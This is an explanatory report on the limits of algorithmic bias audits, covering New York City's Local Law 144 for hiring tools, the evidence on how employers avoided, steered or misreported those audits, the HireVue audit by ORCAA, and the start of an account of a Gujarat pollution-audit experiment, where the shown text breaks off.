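# The limits of AI bias audits: whether companies and agencies can game them, and what the alternatives require

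## What is a bias audit, and what would count as gaming one?

A bias audit tests whether an automated decision system produces different results for different groups of people, such as races or sexes. Employers use such systems to sort job applicants, and lenders, courts and welfare offices use them too. Several laws now rely on bias audits, or on written forecasts of harm known as impact assessments, to keep these systems from discriminating. How well that works depends on how easily the organisation under assessment can shape the result and how much discrimination an honest test misses.

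### A worked example

Take a hiring tool that reads applications and decides who goes on to an interview. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system advances, so it is 50/100 = 0.5 for men and 40/100 = 0.4 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. For men that is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and for women 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. (The figures come from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of the audits produced under Local Law 144, the New York City law that since July 2023 has required yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools.)

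The usual test of whether a ratio is too low is the four-fifths rule, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whether or not it is intended. They generally do not regard a rate above four-fifths that way. In the example, the women's ratio is exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. If it had advanced 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

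One applicant should not carry that much weight, and the agencies never meant the rule to be applied so mechanically. The Code of Federal Regulations also allowed smaller differences to count as adverse impact where they were significant. An impact ratio of 0.8 is stronger evidence of a real difference when there are more applicants. With a hundred applicants on each side, chance alone would produce a gap of ten or more people about one time in six, even if the tool favoured neither sex. With a thousand on each side and the same selection rates, the gap would be a hundred people, and chance would produce one at least that large less than once in a hundred thousand tries. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues point out.

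The legal test is something else. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment, and in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court read it to cover practices that look neutral but fall harder on one group. Duke Power had required a high school diploma and a general intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. Lawyers call a claim of this kind a disparate-impact claim. The Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), set out how one now proceeds:

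- The person complaining must show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity.
- The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
- If the employer manages that, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, and it isn't enough to prove even that, because the claimant must also link the gap to a specific practice. So a tool with a ratio of 0.6 can be lawful if it measures something the job needs and nobody can name an equally good substitute. A tool with a ratio of 0.85 can still be unlawful, and deliberate discrimination is illegal whatever the ratio.

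The rule has also lost its official standing. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which issues the Justice Department's authoritative legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers into race-based decisions. Its main example was New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was unlawful discrimination, so an employer that tries to correct a bad ratio can itself break the law. In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a report from SHRM, a trade body for human-resources managers. Title VII is still in force. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*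 (2026) noted that the June opinion did not end private or state-law disparate-impact claims either. The four-fifths line remains the benchmark researchers have used to interpret most of the hiring audits published so far.

### Who does the auditing

An organisation's own staff can audit its system. Internal auditors tend to have the best access to code and data, and they work closely enough with the engineers to get problems fixed, but the public seldom learns what they found. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* recounts that Amazon eventually shut down a résumé-analysis tool that its reviewers had found to be biased against women, and that a Reuters reporter, not Amazon, made this public.

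A company can instead pay an outside firm to do the audit. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA read HireVue's documentation of one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. In this kind of audit, the client picks and pays the auditor, and has a say in what the auditor examines and what others get to read. Brookings argued that auditing firms have to sell their services, and that over time this affects which firms survive.

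Outsiders also audit systems without being asked. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined a score, sold by a company named Northpointe, that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. No client had commissioned the audit, so none could suppress the result. But journalists and academics who work without the owner's consent have limited access, so they have to rely on whatever records they can get or on a black-box audit, in which the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

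Researchers often label these arrangements first-, second- and third-party audits, but they disagree on what "third-party" means. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, defines a third-party auditor as someone with no contractual relationship to the target. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use the term for an ostensibly independent body commissioned to do the audit, such as the non-profit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 to study its entry into Myanmar. They say that journalists' work is not conventionally considered an audit. So when a vendor advertises a "third-party audit", a reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether the vendor chose and paid the auditor, which is usually what the reader most wants to know.

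All of these differ from an impact assessment, which is a document that describes a system's expected harms and the planned safeguards, usually written by the organisation that wants to use the system. An audit compares what a system does with some stated expectation, while an impact assessment is a forecast. Raji and colleagues describe an impact assessment as more open-ended than an audit, covering the trade-offs behind the decision to build and release the system as well as its measured performance. For example, a welfare office that wants software to pick out claims for fraud checks might write, before anyone has switched the software on or measured anything, that the software could single out immigrant families and that a caseworker will review every flag.

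The line between an audit and an impact assessment is blurry in practice. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in the US Congress, would have made minimum evaluation requirements part of the impact assessment, and an assessment that includes real test results is partly an audit. The difference still matters for honesty, because an outsider with the right data can repeat a measurement and check the result. A forecast that "a caseworker will review every flag" is hard to fault until somebody watches the caseworkers.

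### Why lawmakers turned to audits

Vendors keep their models and data private, and Brookings found that for this reason nobody had systematically analyzed what hiring algorithms do in practice. Employers choosing a tool are not much better informed than the public, since every vendor makes strong claims about "unbiased models". Rejected applicants are worse off, because to prove discrimination they would often need hiring data on many other candidates, and all they have is their own rejection. In theory, a compulsory audit makes a company publish a number when it would otherwise publish none.

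Regulators also lack the staff to do the inspecting themselves. To address this, the 2022 bill proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in 2021 that no government could evaluate every company in person and that audits might work better than regulation. His model was the reporting that companies do on their environmental and social record. Raji and colleagues saw that reporting as a warning, because it covers so many things, under such loose standards, that a certificate can become an empty claim.

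An audit interferes less than a prohibition because it lets the system keep running. Local Law 144, for instance, sets no impact ratio that a tool must reach. There is a respectable argument for this restraint beyond sparing business. Banning a hiring tool hands the decision back to people, whose record is poor. A 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies, cited by Brookings, found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. If some algorithms do better than human recruiters and some do worse, a lawmaker would like to keep the good ones and get rid of the rest. The argument therefore depends on audits being able to tell them apart.

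### Gaming, and the honest miss

An audited organisation games a bias audit when it makes the result look better than the system is. Gaming takes three forms: avoidance, steering and deception. To illustrate all three, suppose a parcel company uses a scoring tool to choose whom to interview for warehouse and office jobs, and a city law requires it to publish a bias audit every year.

**Avoidance** means arranging or describing a system so that no audit is required. Suppose the city's law covers only tools that reject people without human review. The company tells a clerk to click "confirm" on each day's list of rejections. The clerk never overturns one, so applicants fare exactly as they did before, but the company claims the law no longer applies to it. Because no audit is done, there is no misleading result for anyone to catch.

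**Steering** means using permitted choices of data, measure, scope or auditor to get a favourable result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, an impact ratio of 0.6, and 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for office jobs, a ratio of 1. The law allows the company to report each type of job separately or to pool them. If the company pools them, the totals are 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, which gives selection rates of 0.5 and 0.4 and a ratio of 0.8. The tool then passes with accurate published figures, even though it fails badly for warehouse jobs.

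Gerchick and colleagues report that researchers call this "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with scientists who try one statistical analysis after another until they get a significant result. Audits leave a lot of room for it. Brookings observed that, in hiring audits in general, an auditor might examine one model or a random sample of them, might run tests on the company's data or accept statistics the company has already computed, and might publish everything or nothing. The party with the most to lose often makes these choices.

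**Deception** means showing the auditor or the public something other than the system in use. The parcel company would be deceiving the auditor if it handed over a copy of the tool retrained to score men and women alike, but kept using the old version on real applicants. Brookings advised auditors not to assume good faith, and to check the data, code and models they receive for manipulation. This is sound advice, but auditors need enough access to follow it.

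Any of these can contribute to audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit as public proof that a system is fair or lawful. An audit can also make an honest miss, which is a failure to detect real discrimination that nobody tried to hide. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested commercial face recognition software for years, but before 2019 it did not measure whether error rates differed between demographic groups. Vendors therefore had no need to hide any differences. When NIST did measure them, it found that the software misidentified Asian and African American faces up to 100 times more often than the faces of white men. Raji and colleagues, who describe this case, credit an outside audit named Gender Shades with prompting the change.

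An audit that misses bias through an honest mistake can look the same to outsiders as one steered to hide it. In the earlier example of the pooled ratio of 0.8, an auditor might pool the two types of job for a good reason, perhaps because each had too few applicants to analyse alone, and would publish the same number as a company that pooled them to hide the warehouse figures. Outsiders can often show that a choice flattered the result, but much less often why somebody made it, so claims that a company "gamed" its audit deserve some caution.

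The two are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Better enforcement can reduce gaming. A regulator can inspect companies that claim an exemption, fix the permitted choices in advance so that companies have less room to steer the result, and punish anyone who submits a doctored model. None of that would have helped NIST, which needed a better test. The remedies can even conflict. If a law prescribes a single measure for everyone, companies can't choose a more flattering one, but every audit then misses whatever that measure misses. If the law names only race and sex, for example, an honest auditor can comply fully and never learn that a tool rejects disabled applicants.

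## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits that cover only race and sex. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to make bias audits of commercial algorithms compulsory. Its record since July 2023 is therefore the best evidence available of what employers do when they have to publish an audit. Few employers published one, and nobody outside the companies can tell how many were required to.

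### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in late 2021 and left the detailed rules and the enforcement to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) calls the software it covers "automated employment decision tools". An employer that uses one to hire or promote people in the city has three duties:

- It must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. "Independent" means that the auditor has no financial stake in the product or the employer.
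- It must post a summary of the results on its website.
- It must tell candidates that a tool will assess them.

The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each race or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Many tools score applicants rather than select them, and for those the impact ratio compares scoring rates instead of selection rates. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample.

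An employer could post an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, which sets no pass mark. The audit does not cover age, disability, religion or pregnancy. The auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, to avoid publishing ratios based on very few people. Wright and colleagues found that auditors had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

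These duties all fall on the employer, not on the vendor that built the tool, mainly because the city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. But the vendor often holds the data. In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), one auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to complying, and others said that non-disclosure agreements had kept data from them.

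Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, a single violation that lasted all year would cost $1,500 × 365 = $547,500. The law does not specify whether a "violation" means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the maximum could be much higher. Wright and colleagues point out that publishing an audit also carries a legal risk. A low impact ratio on a company's own website is useful evidence in a lawsuit, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the city's fines. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client to break Local Law 144 by not publishing the results. The threat from federal investigators has weakened since Wright and colleagues made this argument in 2024, but companies can still face private lawsuits.

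### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the department's rules, that happens in three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached in another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

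Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives work experience and a phone call 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second weights all three equally. It needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh either of the other criteria, even though the software might treat its applicants in exactly the same way. Neither applicants nor researchers can see these weights, and applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's claim that it is exempt.

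The technical half of the definition also leaves a gap, because it covers only machine learning and similar methods, in which the software determines how much weight to give each feature of an application. Groves and colleagues note that a tool falls outside the law if a person sets those weights by hand, even if they do so to discriminate.

Companies had asked for a narrow definition. Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments the department received in January 2023, during the last round of rule-making, and interviewed 17 auditors and other people who worked with the law. Civil society groups frequently asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" condition, which they said employers would use to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Vendors also pressed for exceptions and more control over the audits. The department did not accept one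 hiring platform's proposal to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. It did say that comments at the January hearing had led to changes in the final rule, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The evidence is decent but indirect. Some interviewees who knew how the law came about said vendors and large employers had worked to weaken it, but the comments submitted to the department show only that industry asked for a narrow definition and got one. The words "substantially assist" were already in the 2021 law, so by 2023 the department could interpret them but not delete them. Some of the paper's authors were also among the civil society commenters, so they had a side in the dispute.

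### Hardly anyone published an audit

In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues sent 155 Cornell University students to look for bias audits as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. On average, a student looking for an audit clicked through 19 pages, often passing privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits that looked similar.

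Outsiders can't tell which of the employers without a posted audit are breaking the law, so Wright and colleagues say that these results don't show a compliance rate of about 5%. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, or might have decided that its tool is exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have a finished audit that it has chosen to hide or has posted somewhere obscure. Similarly, an employer with no notice on its website might send its notices by email. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance" and don't mean the phrase as an accusation.

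The researchers also had Consumer Reports write to the employers. Twenty-six replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied an audit, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The 23 may all have answered honestly, but nobody has checked.

The sample leaned towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so we can learn little from it about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also drew it from a list to which they had added employers whose audits they already knew about, so the figure of 18 in 391 may overstate how common publication is among employers in general. Some companies publish audits when they don't have to. One posted an audit under a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

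Other searches also found few audits. An early search by Fleischer-Black, described in the Cybersecurity Law Report article *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from five companies. Gerchick and colleagues then spent hundreds of hours searching over about 18 months, and found audits for roughly 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They cite an industry survey which found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, although the law may not cover much of that software.

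Even the audits that existed were hard to track. The city keeps no central register, though Gerchick and colleagues recommend one, and some employers or auditors erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The law requires a new audit every year for as long as an employer uses the tool, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports they had found from 2023.

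### What the audits contained

By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports. A report can cover several tools or types of job, and these contained 116 separate audits by 11 auditors. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

This seems to conflict with Wright and colleagues' finding that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in their 13 distinct reports were below 0.8. Most of the difference comes from what each team counted. A report contains dozens of ratios, so most reports can contain a failure even when almost every ratio passes. The nine low ratios could be spread over as many as nine of the 13 reports.

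An even-handed tool can still be counted in the 53%, because chance will often push at least one of an audit's ratios below 0.8. A full audit has 23 ratios (2 for sex, 7 for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the two combined), and some of the groups are tiny. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. When Gerchick and colleagues counted each breakdown separately, such as the one by race, 23% of the breakdowns contained a low ratio. In 41% of those, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White group's rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

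A clean audit doesn't prove much about the employer that posted it either, because the data may come from other employers. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. The rules let an auditor pool these records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that relies on pooled data has to contribute some of its own, according to Groves and colleagues. But Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it, and they say that in theory it could be none. This matters because employers use the same tool differently. One might interview everyone who scores above 50, and another only those who score above 90.

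Audit reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by HireVue appeared to include results from the same underlying analysis, with identical figures for some groups. DCI Consulting Group did all of these audits. Pooling data across employers could be an innocent explanation for the repeated figures, but a JetBlue applicant reading the company's audit could not have known how much of it was about JetBlue.

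Another 16% of the reports used test data, meaning any data other than records of the tool in real use. For the remaining 9%, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind of data the auditor had used. The rules permit test data only when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so with a large enough sample every impact ratio will be close to 1, however the tool treats real applicants. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

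Even with better data, the scoring rate can hide unequal selection, because it counts everyone who scores above the median, and few employers interview all of them. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. An audit that followed the rules would report an impact ratio of 1, or perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 0.16 for men and 0.04 for women, a ratio of 0.25.

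Companies still advertised their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. The results of another audit, which used only test data, appeared on a dashboard with every light green. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had given a failing result. These practices amount to audit-washing, whether or not anyone intended to mislead.

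### What the missing data could hide

Most applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and many do. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several audits the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The rules require auditors to leave applicants with missing information out of the calculation and to state how many there were.

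Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far those people could change the result. Take a group with n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and suppose there are x more applicants whose group nobody knows. At worst for the group, all x belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. At best, all x belong to it and the tool selected every one. The group's true selection rate therefore lies between these limits:

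s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose the tool selected 40 of a group's 80 known applicants, and that the most selected group has a rate of 0.55. The audit would report a selection rate of 40/80 = 0.50 and an impact ratio of 0.50/0.55 = 0.91, comfortably above 0.8. Now add 20 applicants of unknown group:

| Assumption about the 20 unknown applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
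|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 40/80 = 0.50 | 0.91 |
| All in this group, none selected | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.73 |
| All in this group, all selected | 60/100 = 0.60 | 1.09 |

So the published ratio of 0.91 is compatible with anything from 0.73 to 1.09, and the audit can't show whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for every ratio where they had the numbers, and 70% of the lower limits were below 0.8.

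That 70% is a worst case, as they acknowledge. It assumes that every unknown applicant belongs to whichever group is being examined, which can't be true of all the groups at once. They therefore tried the milder assumption that unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as known ones. If the group in the example makes up 40% of known applicants, it gets 8 of the 20 unknowns. The limits become 40/88 and 48/88, which puts the impact ratio between 0.83 and 0.99, so the tool passes either way. Under this assumption, the share of lower limits below 0.8 fell from 70% to 28%.

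Gerchick and colleagues doubt the milder assumption, because earlier research suggests that people who withhold their race or sex are unlikely to be a typical mix. The truth probably lies between the two assumptions. Both percentages measure the share of ratios that can't be shown to be acceptable from the published figures, not the share of tools that discriminate. Even under the milder assumption, more than a quarter of the ratios fall into this group.

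Much of this uncertainty is unnecessary, because the employer knows whom its tool selected even when it doesn't know their race. Suppose the audit in the example had also reported that the tool selected 10 of the 20 unknown applicants. In the worst case for the group, its only members among those 20 would be the 10 the tool rejected, which gives a selection rate of 40/90 and a ratio of 0.81. In the best case, they would be the 10 it selected, which gives 50/90 and a ratio of 1.01. This one extra number, which the law does not require, would have settled the question in the tool's favour.

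### The state checked the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, reports that the Comptroller found the enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the posted audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

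The 17 are possible breaches rather than companies, and nobody has ruled on them. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt were writing for DCI, the firm behind the repeated HireVue results, which sells audits under this law. The department didn't use its formal workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, although it could have done both.

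A more serious weakness is that the department chose the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had already published audits. So it checked only employers that had made some effort to comply. A company that had wrongly declared itself exempt or withheld a bad audit could not have been on the lists.

The department relied on complaints to find everyone else, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working helpline would probably have received few such complaints, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

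In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources for more than a mainly complaint-driven approach. The first point is weak. The department had hardly looked, and most of the people who might have told it something could not get through. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, to review audits more thoroughly, and to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate the 17 potential problems fully. Those refusals leave the biggest gap open. (Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's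 view was that it had the power and rarely used it.)

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026 under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws.

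It is unclear whether anyone has yet been penalized under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in mid-2025, and the Comptroller found that such actions had been rare and that the department had not followed them up. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, still listed the Comptroller's review among the developments employers should know about, which suggests that no major case had followed it by then. Levine's best-known early work has been on pricing and subscriptions. The council has ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

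### Avoidance, steering or incompetence?

Avoidance is probably the largest failure, and it is nearly impossible to prove from outside. An employer that says its recruiters give other things more weight than the tool's score may be telling the truth. It may even have changed its practice because of the law. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the exemption gives employers a reason to rely less on these tools, which many critics would welcome. But an employer that changed only its description of how it hires is gaming the law. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the real weights and a record of how often recruiters departed from the tool's ranking. The department could ask for these, but researchers can't get them.

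Some employers seem to have gone beyond avoidance and hidden finished audits. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, although the law plainly required them to. If the accounts are accurate, this is the clearest misconduct in the record, but they come second-hand from auditors who did not name their clients. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may simply have stopped using the tool in New York. In addition, 53% of published audits contain a low ratio, which counts against the idea that employers publish only favorable results.

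Researchers have shown that employers have the opportunity and motive to steer an audit toward a favorable result, but have not caught anyone doing it. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), note that the law lets an audit leave out particular time periods as long as it discloses this. The employer also chooses the auditor, and may be able to choose between using its own records and records pooled from several employers. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a firm acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but said it would never do so itself. There can also be innocent reasons for each of these choices.

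Incompetence is easier to recognise than gaming, because many of the errors did nothing for the company's image. In 54% of the audits at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition, because the auditor must divide by the highest rate. Most of these audits came from DCI, which explained its method in them, so the cause seems to have been a different reading of the rule. In some reports the selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women, because the US population is split that way. Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that people in the trade still guess applicants' race from their names, which the rules forbid. They said that some early audits were done by another department of the same employer, which had decided that this counted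 as independent.

It is harder to tell whether the random test scores were a deliberate attempt to game the audit. They would make any tool appear unbiased, which is what a company trying to game its audit would want. But the researchers learned of the method from the public record, and someone who meant to deceive would probably have kept it out. Gerchick and colleagues judged that only a small subset of the problems they found came from breaking the rules, which would mean that most of the misleading figures were legal. The 17 potential breaches the Comptroller identified suggest that the illegal share may be larger, but the department has not committed to finding out.

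## Do companies, and the auditors they pay, misreport results?

An employer covered by Local Law 144 chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different firm the next year. The law's independence rule does not count the fee, or the prospect of future fees, as a financial stake. This arrangement creates a conflict of interest because an auditor may lose a client by reporting unfavorable results and may attract others by being known as lenient.

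Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but Brookings described pressures that keep it in check. If an accounting firm approves the books of a company that then collapses, its reputation suffers, as Ernst & Young's did after it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. Investors and creditors can sue the firm, and professional standards limit what it can leave out. In 2021, when Brookings was writing, bias auditors faced none of these pressures. A company doesn't go bankrupt because its hiring tool rejects too many women, so a bad bias audit may never come to light. If somebody sued the company and won, the auditor would not share the liability unless its contract said so.

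An auditor can please a client without falsifying anything, by agreeing to examine only a small part of the business and letting the client describe the findings to the public. This is roughly what happened at HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. The best evidence of paid auditors falsifying results comes from pollution control in India.

### What ORCAA examined and what HireVue advertised

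In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022), Goodman and Trehu warned that AI auditing could turn into audit-washing without clearer standards and more independent auditors. They argued that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst gives a company an excuse for the harm it does.

In one of their examples, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times in the same period, and some of those cases suggested that it had broken wiretapping law. The Federal Trade Commission often requires a company to get an outside assessment like this when it settles a privacy case. These assessments compare a company's privacy programme with the company's own goals, so Google could do well on one while losing in court.

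HireVue had a damaged reputation when it hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. About a year before the results came out, the privacy group EPIC (2021) had complained to the Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. Kevin Parker, who ran HireVue at the time of the audit, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that people had concerns and the company wanted to ease them.

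ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments to screen students and other early-career candidates. The software scores recorded interview answers and simple games for qualities such as dependability, then ranks the candidates. The highest-ranked go on to an interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a person reviews the rest. ORCAA wrote that its work was "not a comprehensive audit". It did not look at HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes that a client picks, such as sales or performance reviews. Brookings thought the audit had left out the models most likely to be biased, and a model trained on performance reviews can pick up the prejudices of the managers who wrote them.

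On January 12, 2021, HireVue (2021) announced the results, slightly changing ORCAA's main finding when quoting it. ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", meaning the ready-made ones it had studied. HireVue replaced "the" with "[HireVue]", so a reader could easily take the finding to cover all the company's assessments. HireVue's next sentence mentioned early-career hiring but called it "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

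HireVue rejected the criticism that followed. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) that HireVue had been open to any type of audit, that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single use, and that this use overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. HireVue also pointed out that it had published the report and named the specific use in its press release. Some of this is fair. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a difficult case, which may have made the audit harder to pass. But HireVue told the public that the case was representative, which its auditor had declined to do. Readers who wanted to check had to sign a legal agreement first, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

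The audit was also shallower than a reader of the announcement would have guessed. ORCAA relied on HireVue's own documents to conclude that the software met fair-hiring standards and gave candidates the same scores that trained human reviewers would have given. Agreement with human reviewers is also a narrow test, because if reviewers mark people down for a foreign accent, software that copies them perfectly will do the same. HireVue was still studying the effect of accents when ORCAA wrote its report. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word on which promised improvements it had made.

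The audit did some good. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score, often because the answers were very short. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, so HireVue had the software score short answers as well, which closed the gap. ORCAA's report doesn't give the scores those candidates then received, so readers can't tell whether the change helped them.

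HireVue's later plans are harder to interpret charitably. It said it would keep working with ORCAA to improve its products, which gave the auditor a continuing interest in the client. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, announced further audits "to affirm the efficacy of our solutions", so the company described the result before anyone had done the work. The next audit came out that April, and HireVue (2021) quoted the new auditor, Landers Workforce Science, as having found no weaknesses that "critically undermine" its approach.

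Goodman and Tréhu's argument fits this case well, but the audit-washing was in HireVue's publicity, not ORCAA's report. ORCAA stated the limits of its work on the report's first two pages, and nothing in the record suggests that it falsified a finding. Other auditors resented the publicity. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a bias-monitoring company, told The Markup that HireVue had turned a thoughtful analysis into marketing and was undermining the whole field.

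### Pollution audits in Gujarat

To find out whether paid auditors falsify results, a researcher needs an independent way to know the correct ones. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had one in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they hire and pay. The auditors visit three times a year and measure pollutants in wastewater and boiler smoke.

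Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed four things:

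- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
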